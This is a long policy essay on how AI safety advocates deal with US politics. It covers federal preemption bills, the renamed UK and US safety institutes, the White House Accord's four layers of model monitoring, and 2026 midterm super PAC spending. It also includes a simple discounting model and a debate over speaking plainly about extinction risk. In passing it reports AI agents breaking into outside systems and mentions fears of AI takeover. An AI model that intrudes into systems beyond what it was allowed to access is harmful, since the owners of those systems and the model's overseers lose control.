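| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Similar duties, and the government could halt a release | Add new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, with no end date |
| November 2026 | Trahan's rewrite | The same, plus disclosure and audits for AI that helps build AI | Keep laws weaker than the federal one |

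Safety advocates who turned down the bargain in 2025 have therefore seen better offers since. This was partly predictable, because Republicans needed at least seven Democratic senators to pass preemption as an ordinary bill and so, as LawAI pointed out at the time, would have to offer some real federal policy. Luck also played a part. Trahan wrote that she supported the draft because of Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos was a warning shot that did a good deal to change the debate, although Leicht had written that even a warning shot would not be enough and that he saw no obvious way for frontier safety to become a bigger political issue.

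Leicht still deserves some credit. Fourteen months after he wrote, Congress has passed no law on frontier safety, and a modest law in 2025 would have given the government a head start before Mythos arrived. His fear that others would make a deal without the safety advocates was also reasonable. In 2026 the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticised a reported White House plan to give technology companies preemption if they supported a package of online safety bills, which did not include frontier safety. By early 2026 Leicht had changed his advice. He had called waiting for the midterms a gamble not worth taking, but *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* advised people to prepare for the window right after them.

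Some of those who wanted better terms were willing to talk. Scott Peters, a Democrat who backed the summer draft so that others could improve it, credited input from researchers and advocates for the better bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Americans for Responsible Innovation has said publicly that it would accept narrow preemption if the federal rules were strong enough. Bullock thinks most of the safety community would support, or at least tolerate, a law that replaced state rules on catastrophic risk with equivalent federal ones and changed nothing else. Most of these people were willing to compromise but thought they were being asked to concede too much. They could say so openly, which is an advantage over Leicht's plan.

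The details of such a bargain still matter because federal preemption of state laws is easier to write than a system of safety audits. One sentence can stop fifty states from regulating, but an auditing system needs standards, staff and auditors who don't yet exist. When OpenAI proposed a federal framework in 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the company had specified preemption far more fully than the methods for measuring risk or the institutions to do it. An advocate who accepts such a deal gives up the state laws immediately and gets the safety measures later, if at all. She could ask for preemption to begin only when the audits do.

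House Republicans have not given up on the earlier terms. In late November Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer bill before the new Congress meets on January 3, as Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

### Two institutes with new names

The British and American governments each set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, when safety was a popular cause. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI was then openly calling for the most powerful models to be licensed. By 2025 the politics had changed, and each government dropped "safety" from its institute's name.

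In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, days after joining the United States in declining to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Ministers said the institute would concentrate on serious threats such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. But much of the work the safety community cared about continued. The institute kept testing frontier models, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend.

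The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained about censorship and regulation when he announced the change. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* describes the centre's new mission as standards and coordination with industry rather than safety evaluation. Yet the centre kept evaluating models, and by May 2026 it had agreements to test new ones from Microsoft, Google and xAI before release. Obernolte and Trahan's summer draft would have given it $100 million a year and the power to regulate auditors.

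These cases favour accommodation. A government that saw "safety" as a left-wing cause kept paying people to check whether models could help build weapons, and when officials became alarmed about Mythos, they already had an institution to build on. If the American staff had resigned over the name, officials would probably have had only an empty office.

Two things limit what this example shows. The institutes belong to governments, so ministers chose the new names and the staff could only decide whether to stay. Also, nobody knows whether the new names saved the work. Officials in both countries had their own reasons to worry about cyberattacks and weapons, and might have funded the tests under any name. Work on bias had no similar support, and the British institute stopped doing it. The outcome was good for people who cared mostly about catastrophe, but it included a loss for people who cared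 about discrimination.

### Agreeing with the president, and with the race

In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of scaring people to get regulations that suited it. Dario Amodei replied a week later with a public statement that stressed how much the company and the administration agreed on. He praised Trump's AI Action Plan, agreed with recent remarks by Vice President JD Vance, mentioned Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon, and wrote that the company and the administration both wanted America to lead in AI.

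Most of this was a change of emphasis. Amodei also defended Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium and its support for SB 53, and he again argued against selling advanced chips to China, which was then the administration's policy. An official who read to the end would have had a fair idea of where the company stood.

The statement doesn't seem to have gained Anthropic much. In 2026 the Pentagon ended its work with Anthropic after a dispute over the company's limits on military use, while OpenAI reached its own agreement. On June 12 the administration used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice meant taking it away from everyone. In September, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) still described Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman". Perhaps the administration would have treated Anthropic even worse without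 the statement, but friendly words alone don't seem to have protected the company much when officials wanted things that Amodei wasn't offering.

His appeal to American leadership is part of a wider strategy. Advocates and companies often present safety as a way to beat China. They argue for securing models so that Chinese spies can't steal them, keeping the best chips at home, and testing systems so that American products are more reliable. This reaches people who would stop listening at the word "regulation". Officials who wanted to win the race also had a use for safety testing. In September 2025, the renamed American centre published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less secure than American ones.

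The argument has won support for chip restrictions from people who agree on little else. In November 2026 the Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both supported adding them to the annual defence bill. One proposal in circulation would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. But much of the momentum came from the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, and the administration had been approving chip sales even as it talked constantly about beating China. Licensing records described by Lau and colleagues show that the Commerce Department had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent.

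By November 2025, accelerationists were also using the race argument to argue for preemption, as Leicht noted in *The Night Before Preemption*. If the aim is to beat China, a state law that slows American companies looks like a mistake. The argument therefore works best for measures that put little burden on American developers or that hurt Chinese ones. Advocates who want a pause can't rely on it unless they also explain how to make China stop too.

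### The White House Accord

Trump and the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and making sure that models don't hack into other systems.
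2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This design is sensible on paper, and banks use something similar, with separate people to run the controls, check them and report to the board. But the accord creates no new legal requirements, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". The findings go to the company's own board, which may prefer to keep bad news about a profitable model quiet.

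On December 3 the companies and the administration agreed on dates. By December 31 each company is to have an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will monitor its models' alignment. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to CNA (2026). The dates are the accord's most useful result so far, because anyone can check in February whether the companies have named their auditors.

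The signatures improved safety only if the companies would have done less without them. The companies would have faced some of these duties anyway, because California and New York have passed laws on safety plans and incident reports, and Illinois has passed one that requires outside audits. Bullock expects the Illinois audits to get worse, because the companies choose and pay the auditors and will tend to hire the least troublesome ones. The accord has the same weakness and has no regulator who could fix it.

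The accord probably makes the biggest difference at the companies that were doing the least about safety. Bullock describes xAI's published safety framework as bare, and a company like that may now have to hire people to check controls it had hardly described. Anthropic already had a detailed policy and some outside review, so signing changed less there.

The choice was harder for Amodei than for the others because he had been publicly calling for a slower pace. If he had refused, the other five would presumably have signed anyway. Anthropic would have missed the regular meetings at which the signatories are to agree on standards, and would have given Trump another reason to attack it. By signing, he secured a place at those meetings and remained free to criticise the accord, telling reporters the same day that it was only "a start".

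But Amodei's signature was useful to people who don't want AI safety laws. Sacks said on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump. An official can more easily tell Congress that the problem is being handled if the industry's best-known critic of AI risks has signed. Amodei's remark limits this harm only if he keeps repeating it when Congress takes up a bill. On balance, signing looks defensible, since Anthropic gave up no stated principle and the accord may lead to audits at companies that had none. Signing would look much worse if Anthropic started citing the accord as a reason to hold off on legislation.

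Signing the accord did not give companies immunity. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The investigation may indirectly help enforce the accord, because a company that publicly promises audits and doesn't carry them out could be accused of deceiving its customers.

### How long such gains last

On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced on its website that Microsoft, Google and xAI would give government scientists their new models for security testing before release. It looked like a clear win for people who had worked quietly with the administration. Later that month the page disappeared. The link led first to an error message and then to the testing centre's general website, which didn't give details of the arrangement. The Next Web reports that neither the department nor the companies explained the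 removal.

The centre still existed after the deletion, and the companies may have gone on sending it their models for testing. But the department could remove the official text without a vote or hearing, and once it did, outsiders could no longer use that text to check whether a company had done what it agreed to.

Later arrangements have had the same problem. The administration drew up a new framework for reviewing frontier models and shared its outline with a few technology companies, but not with the public. IAPP (2026) describes a letter from advocacy groups asking for the details and a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy to obtain them. The Fable order in June showed that the same government could become very strict almost overnight, with no formal process for the company. Gains that depend on an official's goodwill can change or disappear with his mood.

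A statute is safer, though legislators can still weaken it. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024, then faced lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the state replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled, and that a privacy group said the new law removed many testing requirements. Still, legislators had to pass the new law and the governor had to sign it, so voters can at least find out who weakened the old one. In Utah, the White House helped to stop a Republican's AI safety bill by writing to the state senate that it was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

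## What accommodation costs over time

An advocate who softens her message for a senator gets her meeting within a week. The harm comes later, and she will tend to underrate it because she may never trace it back to that meeting.

### Five ways the costs build up

People discount what someone tells them once they notice that it changes with whoever is in power. The economist Stephen Morris showed in *Political Correctness* (2001) how this can happen even to an honest adviser. In his model, the adviser knows something that a decision-maker needs to hear, and the two want the same outcome, but the decision-maker suspects that she is biased towards one answer. If she gives that answer, even when it is true, he will trust her less next time, so she is tempted to give the other one. If she cares enough about being heard in future, her advice tells him nothing, because he knows she would have said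 the acceptable thing either way. An advocate who doesn't want a senator to think of her as a doomsayer faces the same temptation.

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had a similar problem with voters. In 2025 he said that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, as the public turned against data centres (the buildings full of computers that AI runs on), he announced a halt to new permits for them. A campaign group found that the state was still issuing some, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause "in name only" and beat him in November. But voters don't always punish a late change of position. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, won after he too grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, according to Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove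 votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

A concession can also lead to further demands. Economists study this with the example of a chain store that faces one possible competitor after another. David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that if competitors are even slightly unsure whether the store prefers to fight, the store can gain overall by fighting the early ones at a loss, so that later ones stay away. An organisation that gives in to the first demand loses this protection, and everyone else who might want something from it can see that. If it will face only one demand, giving in does it no further harm.

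Nvidia's dealings with the Trump administration fit this pattern, though they don't prove it. In August 2025 the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from selling H20 chips in China. Four months later Trump allowed it to sell the H200 there as well, and asked for 25%. The H200 is a much better chip, so the government might have asked for a larger share anyway. But by then Nvidia had accepted that the government could charge it for permission to export.

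Accommodation can also hide what a whole group thinks. Timur Kuran, another economist, calls it preference falsification when people misstate what they want because of social pressure. Each person who hides a view makes it look rarer, which gives the next person more reason to hide it, until people who hold a common view each think they are alone. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran used this to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked stable until 1989 and then fell within months, once enough people had spoken up for others to join them safely.

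Suppose ten AI researchers each decide to talk to Congress only about cyberattacks. A senator who meets all ten will conclude that experts worry about cyberattacks. An eleventh researcher will conclude the same, and may start to think her own fear of extinction is eccentric.

Republican politicians may have misjudged one another in this way over data centres. Trump loudly backed the centres, but 52% of Republicans opposed having one in their community, according to an August survey described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Many Republican candidates distanced themselves from unrestricted building only as the election neared. Some may have had doubts for months but thought that few in their party shared them, while others were probably just responding to the polls.

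A body may absorb an organisation that hoped to influence it. The sociologist Philip Selznick described this in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. He called it co-optation when an organisation takes possible opponents into its own structure to protect itself. Sometimes the newcomers get only a share of the responsibility, for example as members of a citizens' committee that has to defend decisions it can't change, but sometimes they get real power, as the region's established farm interests did at the TVA. The agency gave them control over much of its agricultural work to avoid a fight, and they steered the work towards better-off farmers.

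An advocate who joins an official's advisory board has to ask whether she can change anything there or is only lending it her name. A movement that takes in powerful partners also risks being changed by them. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024) points out that safety advocates helped found three of the leading AI companies. Many people who joined such companies to make them more careful now have salaries, shares and friendships that depend on the companies keeping up with their rivals.

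Finally, an organisation can get so close to one party that the other treats it as an opponent. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million in the 2026 elections, mainly to Republicans. After the Democrats won, Senator Ed Markey said that technology executives would have to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas he and his colleagues would print. These are only threats so far, since Democrats don't take over the committees until January. The safety community had the same problem with the other party when Trump's officials treated "safety" as Joe Biden's cause. Nonpartisanship rules can reduce this risk, but they can't control how a party sees an organisation.

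### A simple model

Being close to one party does little harm until that party loses, so the organisation has to weigh an immediate benefit against later harm. A simple model, invented for illustration, shows how the comparison works.

Suppose an organisation gains g each year from accommodating a powerholder while he stays in power. Each year there is a chance q that power changes hands, and if it does, the organisation loses c every year from the following year on. It values anything that happens next year at a fraction d of what it would be worth this year. Both g and c are measured relative to never having accommodated him.

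A cost of c every year forever, valued when it begins, totals c + cd + cd² + …, which equals c/(1 − d).

Now let V be the value of accommodating at the start of a year in which the present powerholder is in office. The organisation gets g this year. Next year, with chance 1 − q, it is in the same position again, which is worth V. With chance q it starts paying the permanent cost instead. Both outcomes are a year away, so we multiply them by d:

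V = g + d(1 − q)V − dq · c/(1 − d)

If we collect the terms in V on the left, we get:

V · [1 − d(1 − q)] = g − c · d · q/(1 − d)

The bracket on the left is always positive, so accommodation is worthwhile only if g is greater than c · d · q/(1 − d). That is, this year's gain has to exceed the chance that power changes hands at the end of the year, multiplied by the organisation's total losses if it does.

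The table gives the result for a yearly chance of change of 0.25, which means that the powerholder stays for four years on average.

| Value of next year relative to this year (d) | Permanent cost of 1 a year, when it begins | The same cost, seen a year earlier | Gain needed for each unit of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 2.25 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 19 | 4.75 |

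The gain must exceed 2.25 times the loss at d = 0.9, but only a quarter of the loss at d = 0.5.

If an advocate thinks each year brings a 50% chance of AI passing the point after which nothing she does will matter, she might reasonably value next year half as much as this year. Ordinary impatience would hardly make anyone discount the future that steeply. The gains from accommodation come first and the costs come later, so most of the costs fall in years that she doesn't expect to matter. This is why people who think little time is left are more willing to accommodate.

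They can lose a lot if they are wrong. Suppose the yearly gain equals the yearly cost. At d = 0.5 the deal is worth 1.2 times the yearly cost, so the advocate takes it. If d should have been 0.9, the same deal loses her about 3.8 times the yearly cost. In this example she loses more by wrongly assuming that time is short than by wrongly assuming that it is long. But a year of influence might be worth far more if it is among the last that matter, which would make g larger.

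The model leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- A gain may outlast the powerholder. If the advocate uses her access to get a law passed or a testing centre founded, she goes on benefiting after he leaves. This is the best argument for accommodation, and the model ignores it.
- The cost may not last for good. Power can change back, or the new powerholder may not care what she said to the old one.
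- Power in the United States changes on known dates, and often only in part. The chance that the Democrats would take Congress was close to zero in any month before November 2026 and high in that one, and Trump is still president.
- Some costs start immediately. The advocate can lose the trust of her own supporters while the senator she pleased is still in office.
- The model treats honest and dishonest accommodation alike. A lie that pays on these terms is still a lie.

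Nobody can measure g or c precisely either. The model is mainly useful for showing what someone must believe for a particular bargain to make sense.

### Ngo's argument about seeking influence

Organisations usually accommodate people to gain influence. In an essay he wrote while working at OpenAI, Richard Ngo argued that seeking influence has a drawback of its own, whoever is in power.

Ngo begins by claiming that the safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that increase its power. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence inside governments and companies, favours people who share its worries when hiring and making grants, and argues for keeping some research and model weights secret. He doesn't accuse anyone of selfishness, and he accepts that nobody gets anything done without some power-seeking. But he thinks the safety community does more of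 it than most advocacy groups, because it judges actions by their results, believes that time is short and has concentrated on winning over elites.

Ngo next claims that people resist anyone who seems to be gathering power. Outsiders can't check motives, and people often use good arguments as cover for getting what they want, so outsiders look at who would gain power if a proposal succeeded. He explains several attacks on the safety community this way, including complaints about billionaire funding, distrustful press coverage and the rise of a movement for open-source AI.

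Lastly, he expects these conflicts to get worse. As more people realise how important control over AI is, the fights over it will attract people who are extremely good at winning them, and a plan that depends on having power will become riskier.

Ngo recommends that safety advocates do more work that outsiders can see as legitimate, such as informing the public and designing ways to keep anyone from getting too much power. He also recommends that they care less about whether an official already worries about AI and more about whether the official is competent, since the risks will become obvious to competent people anyway. In a later addition, he warns against thinking it is your job to make things go well. People who think this try to control others, and when the others resist, they want even more control.

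If Ngo is right, secret accommodation is especially risky. If reporters find out that a safety group quietly changed its demands to get close to an official, outsiders will see a group gathering power, however good its reasons were. Anton Leicht's plan for groups to feign objections to a deal would have given evidence to anyone who already suspected them.

One weakness of the argument is that Ngo doesn't measure how much power the safety community seeks compared with, say, environmental groups or trade unions, which also raise money, lobby and recruit students. Another is that if safety advocates stop seeking influence, companies that want fewer rules will keep seeking it. Ngo partly accepts this, and says that avoiding bad publicity often does more harm than the publicity itself.

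A later comment on the essay makes a more serious objection, that AI safety would have become a partisan issue however its advocates behaved. American voters have sorted themselves into two hostile camps, so any prominent issue tends to become associated with one of them, and the commenter thinks only electoral reform, such as proportional voting, would change this. Advocates therefore have to choose how much attention to seek, because attention helps divide the parties but is also needed to pass laws. This complicates Ngo's advice to inform the public, since doing so makes the issue more prominent.

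The politics of data centres gives some support to both views. Democratic candidates took up the issue and Trump took the opposite position, as the commenter would expect. But most Republican voters in the August survey opposed data centres near them, so politicians have divided more sharply than the public.

### What the money bought in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 elections are a good test of how long political favour lasts, because two rival networks each spent tens of millions of dollars trying to buy it. Both work through super PACs, funds that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants a light federal law that overrides state rules, while Public First wants stricter rules and gets money from AI safety advocates, including Dario Amodei. Anthropic's gifts to Public First's affiliated nonprofit can't be spent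 on elections, but the network still depends partly on a company it wants regulated.

The table draws on NDTV Profit and Gage.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| New York primary in June | $8 million against Alex Bores, who lost | $15 million for Bores |
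| Competitive races in November | Lost all three it chose | Its Democrats won, but most of its Republicans lost |

These totals depend on which spending is counted. Gage includes only the independent spending that groups report to the Federal Election Commission, which comes to $72.3 million for all the AI super PACs together.

A win rate counts every race equally, including those that money had no chance of changing, so comparing Leading the Future's 85% with Public First's 59% can be misleading. Fairshake, the crypto industry super PAC whose methods Leading the Future copied, had a success rate of about 92%, according to its spokesman. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake had won all 74 where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake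 spent went to candidates who lost.

A donor can get a high win rate by giving small amounts to candidates who are likely to win anyway. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, most of it on safe seats. The three competitive races it lost are better evidence of what its money could do, but three is a small sample. If each race had been a coin toss, it would have had a one in eight chance of losing all three.

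Donors also support safe candidates because the winners will remember them, but those winners may not do what the donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among its top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". By contrast, Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who got nearly $600,000, stressed innovation and competitiveness, much as the network would want. Its backers may still benefit, because blocking a bill takes far fewer allies than passing one. We will know more once Congress votes on AI bills.

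The New York primary shows that even a victory can bring the winning side little. Leading the Future attacked Bores because he had helped write the state's AI safety law, and he lost. But the seat went to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and who told both camps in his victory speech that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you", as Fortune (2026) reports. Public First Action, the nonprofit side of the rival network, raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, around the time of the primary. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), its organisers credited a growing backlash against spending like Leading the Future's. This backlash is the defensive reaction Ngo described, though here it helped the safety community.

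### How Leading the Future became a liability

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave Leading the Future $25 million in 2025. The network said they would give another $25 million in 2026, and told the New York Times in February that it expected the money by the end of March. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that the money never came.

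OpenAI's employees had criticised the donation as an attempt by company leaders to block regulation. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on June 1 the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed a blog post about the company's politics for staff. The published post said that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI. Ten days after it appeared, Brockman told staff that he felt terrible about how the network kept reflecting on the company, and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". NDTV Profit links his withdrawal to anger among employees after the New York primary on June 23. But if the post came out soon after the preview, he wrote the message before the primary.

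Others followed. In July a group of OpenAI employees said they would give more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC. In September about 100 Democratic campaign workers urged their party's leaders to refuse Leading the Future's money, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). In October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said he would not give again.

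Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October the AI networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. He reports that campaign-finance observers believed the networks had realised how unpopular AI was.

All this happened while Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress. In the simple model, accommodation does the organisation no harm until power changes hands, but the Brockmans' donation was already causing trouble inside OpenAI five months before the election. Employees can leave or embarrass a company at any time, and OpenAI depends on people its rivals would gladly hire.

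### Whether AI decided the election

Voters dislike much about AI. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. In the same poll, 23% called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but that other issues mattered more.

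Mills reports that in a survey by Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. This is compatible with the previous result, because Buchanan was apparently reporting people's main reason, and a voter can say that data centres were a major factor but still base their vote on the price of petrol. When Buchanan asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, AI companies and data centres ranked alongside health insurers and drug companies.

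The August survey found that people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote for Democrats, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographic differences. But the survey can't show whether opposition to data centres changed how people planned to vote. Some people who already disliked Trump may have turned against data centres because he supported them.

Party seems to have mattered more than AI money in the election. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so nearly any group that spent against Republicans would look successful. If AI had decided many races, Republicans who wanted stricter rules should have done better than those with the industry's support. But Gage lists five Republicans whom Public First backed, and four of them lost. In Florida's 25th district, Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a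 Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported in the primaries.

The best evidence that AI affected an election comes from South Carolina, which Trump carried by 18 points in 2024. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. Still, this was one race in a very good year for Democrats, who also won in other states that had looked safe for Republicans.

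Local ballot measures are better evidence, because voters weren't choosing between parties. The side opposed to data centres won 40 of 41, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told a Newsweek panel that Democratic and Republican areas had voted similarly. But these votes were about building data centres, and when people were asked in the August survey why they objected to them, 28% mentioned the environment and 10% mentioned utility bills, while only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. An advocate who tells a senator that voters have demanded protection from catastrophic AI would be claiming more than this evidence supports.

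Public First tried to keep AI safety from becoming a partisan issue by running one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. After the November elections, most of the candidates it helped elect to Congress are Democrats, but an AI safety bill will still need Republican votes in the Senate.

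## How plainly safety advocates should speak to officials

An advocate who thinks AI could kill everyone can say so to an official, or she can talk about a danger he will find easier to accept, such as hacking, bioweapons or lost jobs. Officials are busy and afraid of looking foolish, and a bill about hacking may pass where a bill about human extinction would be laughed at. But an official who hears only the milder message will prepare for a smaller danger than the one she believes in, and if he finds out that she held back her main worry, he will discount what she tells him afterwards.

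### Soares's argument for candour

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks people who understand the danger of AI should say what they believe, loudly and often, especially if they work in policy. He made this case in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which he wrote in 2025, shortly before he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything.

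Soares argues that a listener tends to adopt an advocate's attitude towards extinction, so he is more likely to take the threat seriously if she does than if she mentions it as though it were shameful. Soares thinks she is justified in treating it as serious, since Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and some of the most cited researchers share the worry. He suggests asking a dismissive listener what he knows that they don't. This argument has limited force, because other eminent researchers think the danger is small, and an official who knows this may feel that she has named only the experts who agree with her.

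Soares also thinks that softened arguments don't make sense, and that listeners notice. His example is SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters, some of them his friends, to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for rules strong enough to prevent it. Instead, as he describes it, the bill more or less asked companies to file annual safety reports. A politician could fairly wonder why drafters who believed that everyone might die were asking for reports. Soares thinks politicians concluded that the bill was about something else. JD Vance, for instance, complained that AI regulation would protect big technology firms from new competitors.

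Soares gives two more reasons in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to the book. A law against deepfakes, or even against AI-made bioweapons, would do little to stop anyone from building superintelligence. There may also not be time to spend many years leading officials from familiar problems to unfamiliar ones.

Lastly, he says that officials respond well to plain speech. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest claim anyone made was that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that his worries were much bigger. He feared that self-improving AI would wipe out humanity, and thought it could start in as little as three years.

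The book didn't soften its message, and it also did better than Soares expected. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for comments. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares acknowledges that most of the famous strangers they contacted didn't answer, most elected officials declined, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it publicly. Officials who agree in private but won't say so in public may not be much help when Congress votes, though each of them may be keeping quiet because the others are.

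SB 1047 is the weakest part of Soares's case. One of the bill's drafters thought it had failed because it was slightly too controversial, and that a milder bill might have become law. Soares admits that he and the drafter each read the veto as support for what they already thought. He also makes the bill sound weaker than it was. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and it would have allowed California's attorney general to sue them. Politicians who called the bill a threat to competition may have understood the drafters' fears and thought they were wrong.

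### Replies from people who share his worries

Many of those who answered Soares agreed that advocates shouldn't sound ashamed, but they had several objections.

An early version of Soares's essay advised people to share their concerns as if they were "obvious and sensible". One critic replied that it is a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't find it so. A senator who hears a contested claim presented as common knowledge may feel pushed. It is better to tell him which claims nearly all experts accept and which are the speaker's own judgment. Soares agreed that speakers should start from what the listener believes, and said he didn't want anyone to fake certainty. He did think people could say with confidence that companies are trying to build machines smarter than humans with very little idea of what they are doing, and that this is reckless.

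Colleagues also disagree about the chance that AI kills everyone, with some putting it at around 25% and others above 90%. Soares thinks that people who focus on this dispute give officials a confusing set of doubts, even though both camps agree that the race to superintelligence should stop. A critic who argued from the lower figure disagreed, because if disaster is far from certain, a badly run campaign to stop AI could make things worse. Iranian leftists, for example, wanted the Shah gone but didn't get the government they hoped for. This critic couldn't honestly tell an official "this should stop" without saying what kind of stop. Someone else pointed out that some people have the opposite failing. They would gladly stop if the world could manage it safely, but they tell outsiders only that stopping is naive.

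Soares calls mild messages cowardly, which assumes that the people giving them privately believe something stronger, and many don't. One of his critics thought SB 1047 as written would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, though it was far from everything one would want. Plenty of people in Washington also worry mainly about bioweapons. Soares's suggested test for them is whether they would still begin with bioweapons if everyone already accepted that the race to superintelligence was suicidal. An advocate can usefully ask herself this, but nobody else can check her answer.

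The same critic doubted that a blunter SB 1047 would have done better, since the companies and investors who lobbied against it would hardly have preferred a stricter bill. Soares conceded that, as far as he could remember, he had expected a blunter bill to be less likely to pass, but said he wanted it for its effect on the debate. An advocate may have to choose between a modest law this year and politicians who understand the problem a few years later. Which is better depends on how much the law would do and how much time she thinks is left to act.

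Some also thought officials had become more receptive because AI had improved, regardless of what advocates said. Someone who had worked on a report in 2023 remembered strong resistance to the word "extinction", and thought that resistance had gone by 2025. Soares replied that he had been well received since the summer of 2023, and that blunt people had helped to change the mood. But he accepted his friend's point that courage which worked in 2025 might have failed two years earlier.

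### If the alarm proves false

People remember warnings that turn out to be wrong. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed far fewer than that, and opponents of environmental rules still bring him up. If safety advocates tell Congress that AI will kill everyone by 2030, and it doesn't, Congress could stop listening shortly before they most need its attention.

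Even an accurate warning will usually look wrong. Suppose an advocate correctly says there is a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years. Nine times out of ten, the decade will pass without one. A senator who remembers only that the advocate said AI would kill us will think she was mistaken.

Soares and Yudkowsky don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive. In 2025, the heads of AI companies were saying that AI could outperform human AI researchers within one to four years. Soares hopes they are wrong, but says that neither he nor policymakers know that they are, so somebody has to sound the alarm now. That is a good reason to speak before being certain, but it doesn't explain how to keep an official's trust if four years pass and AI still hasn't outperformed those researchers.

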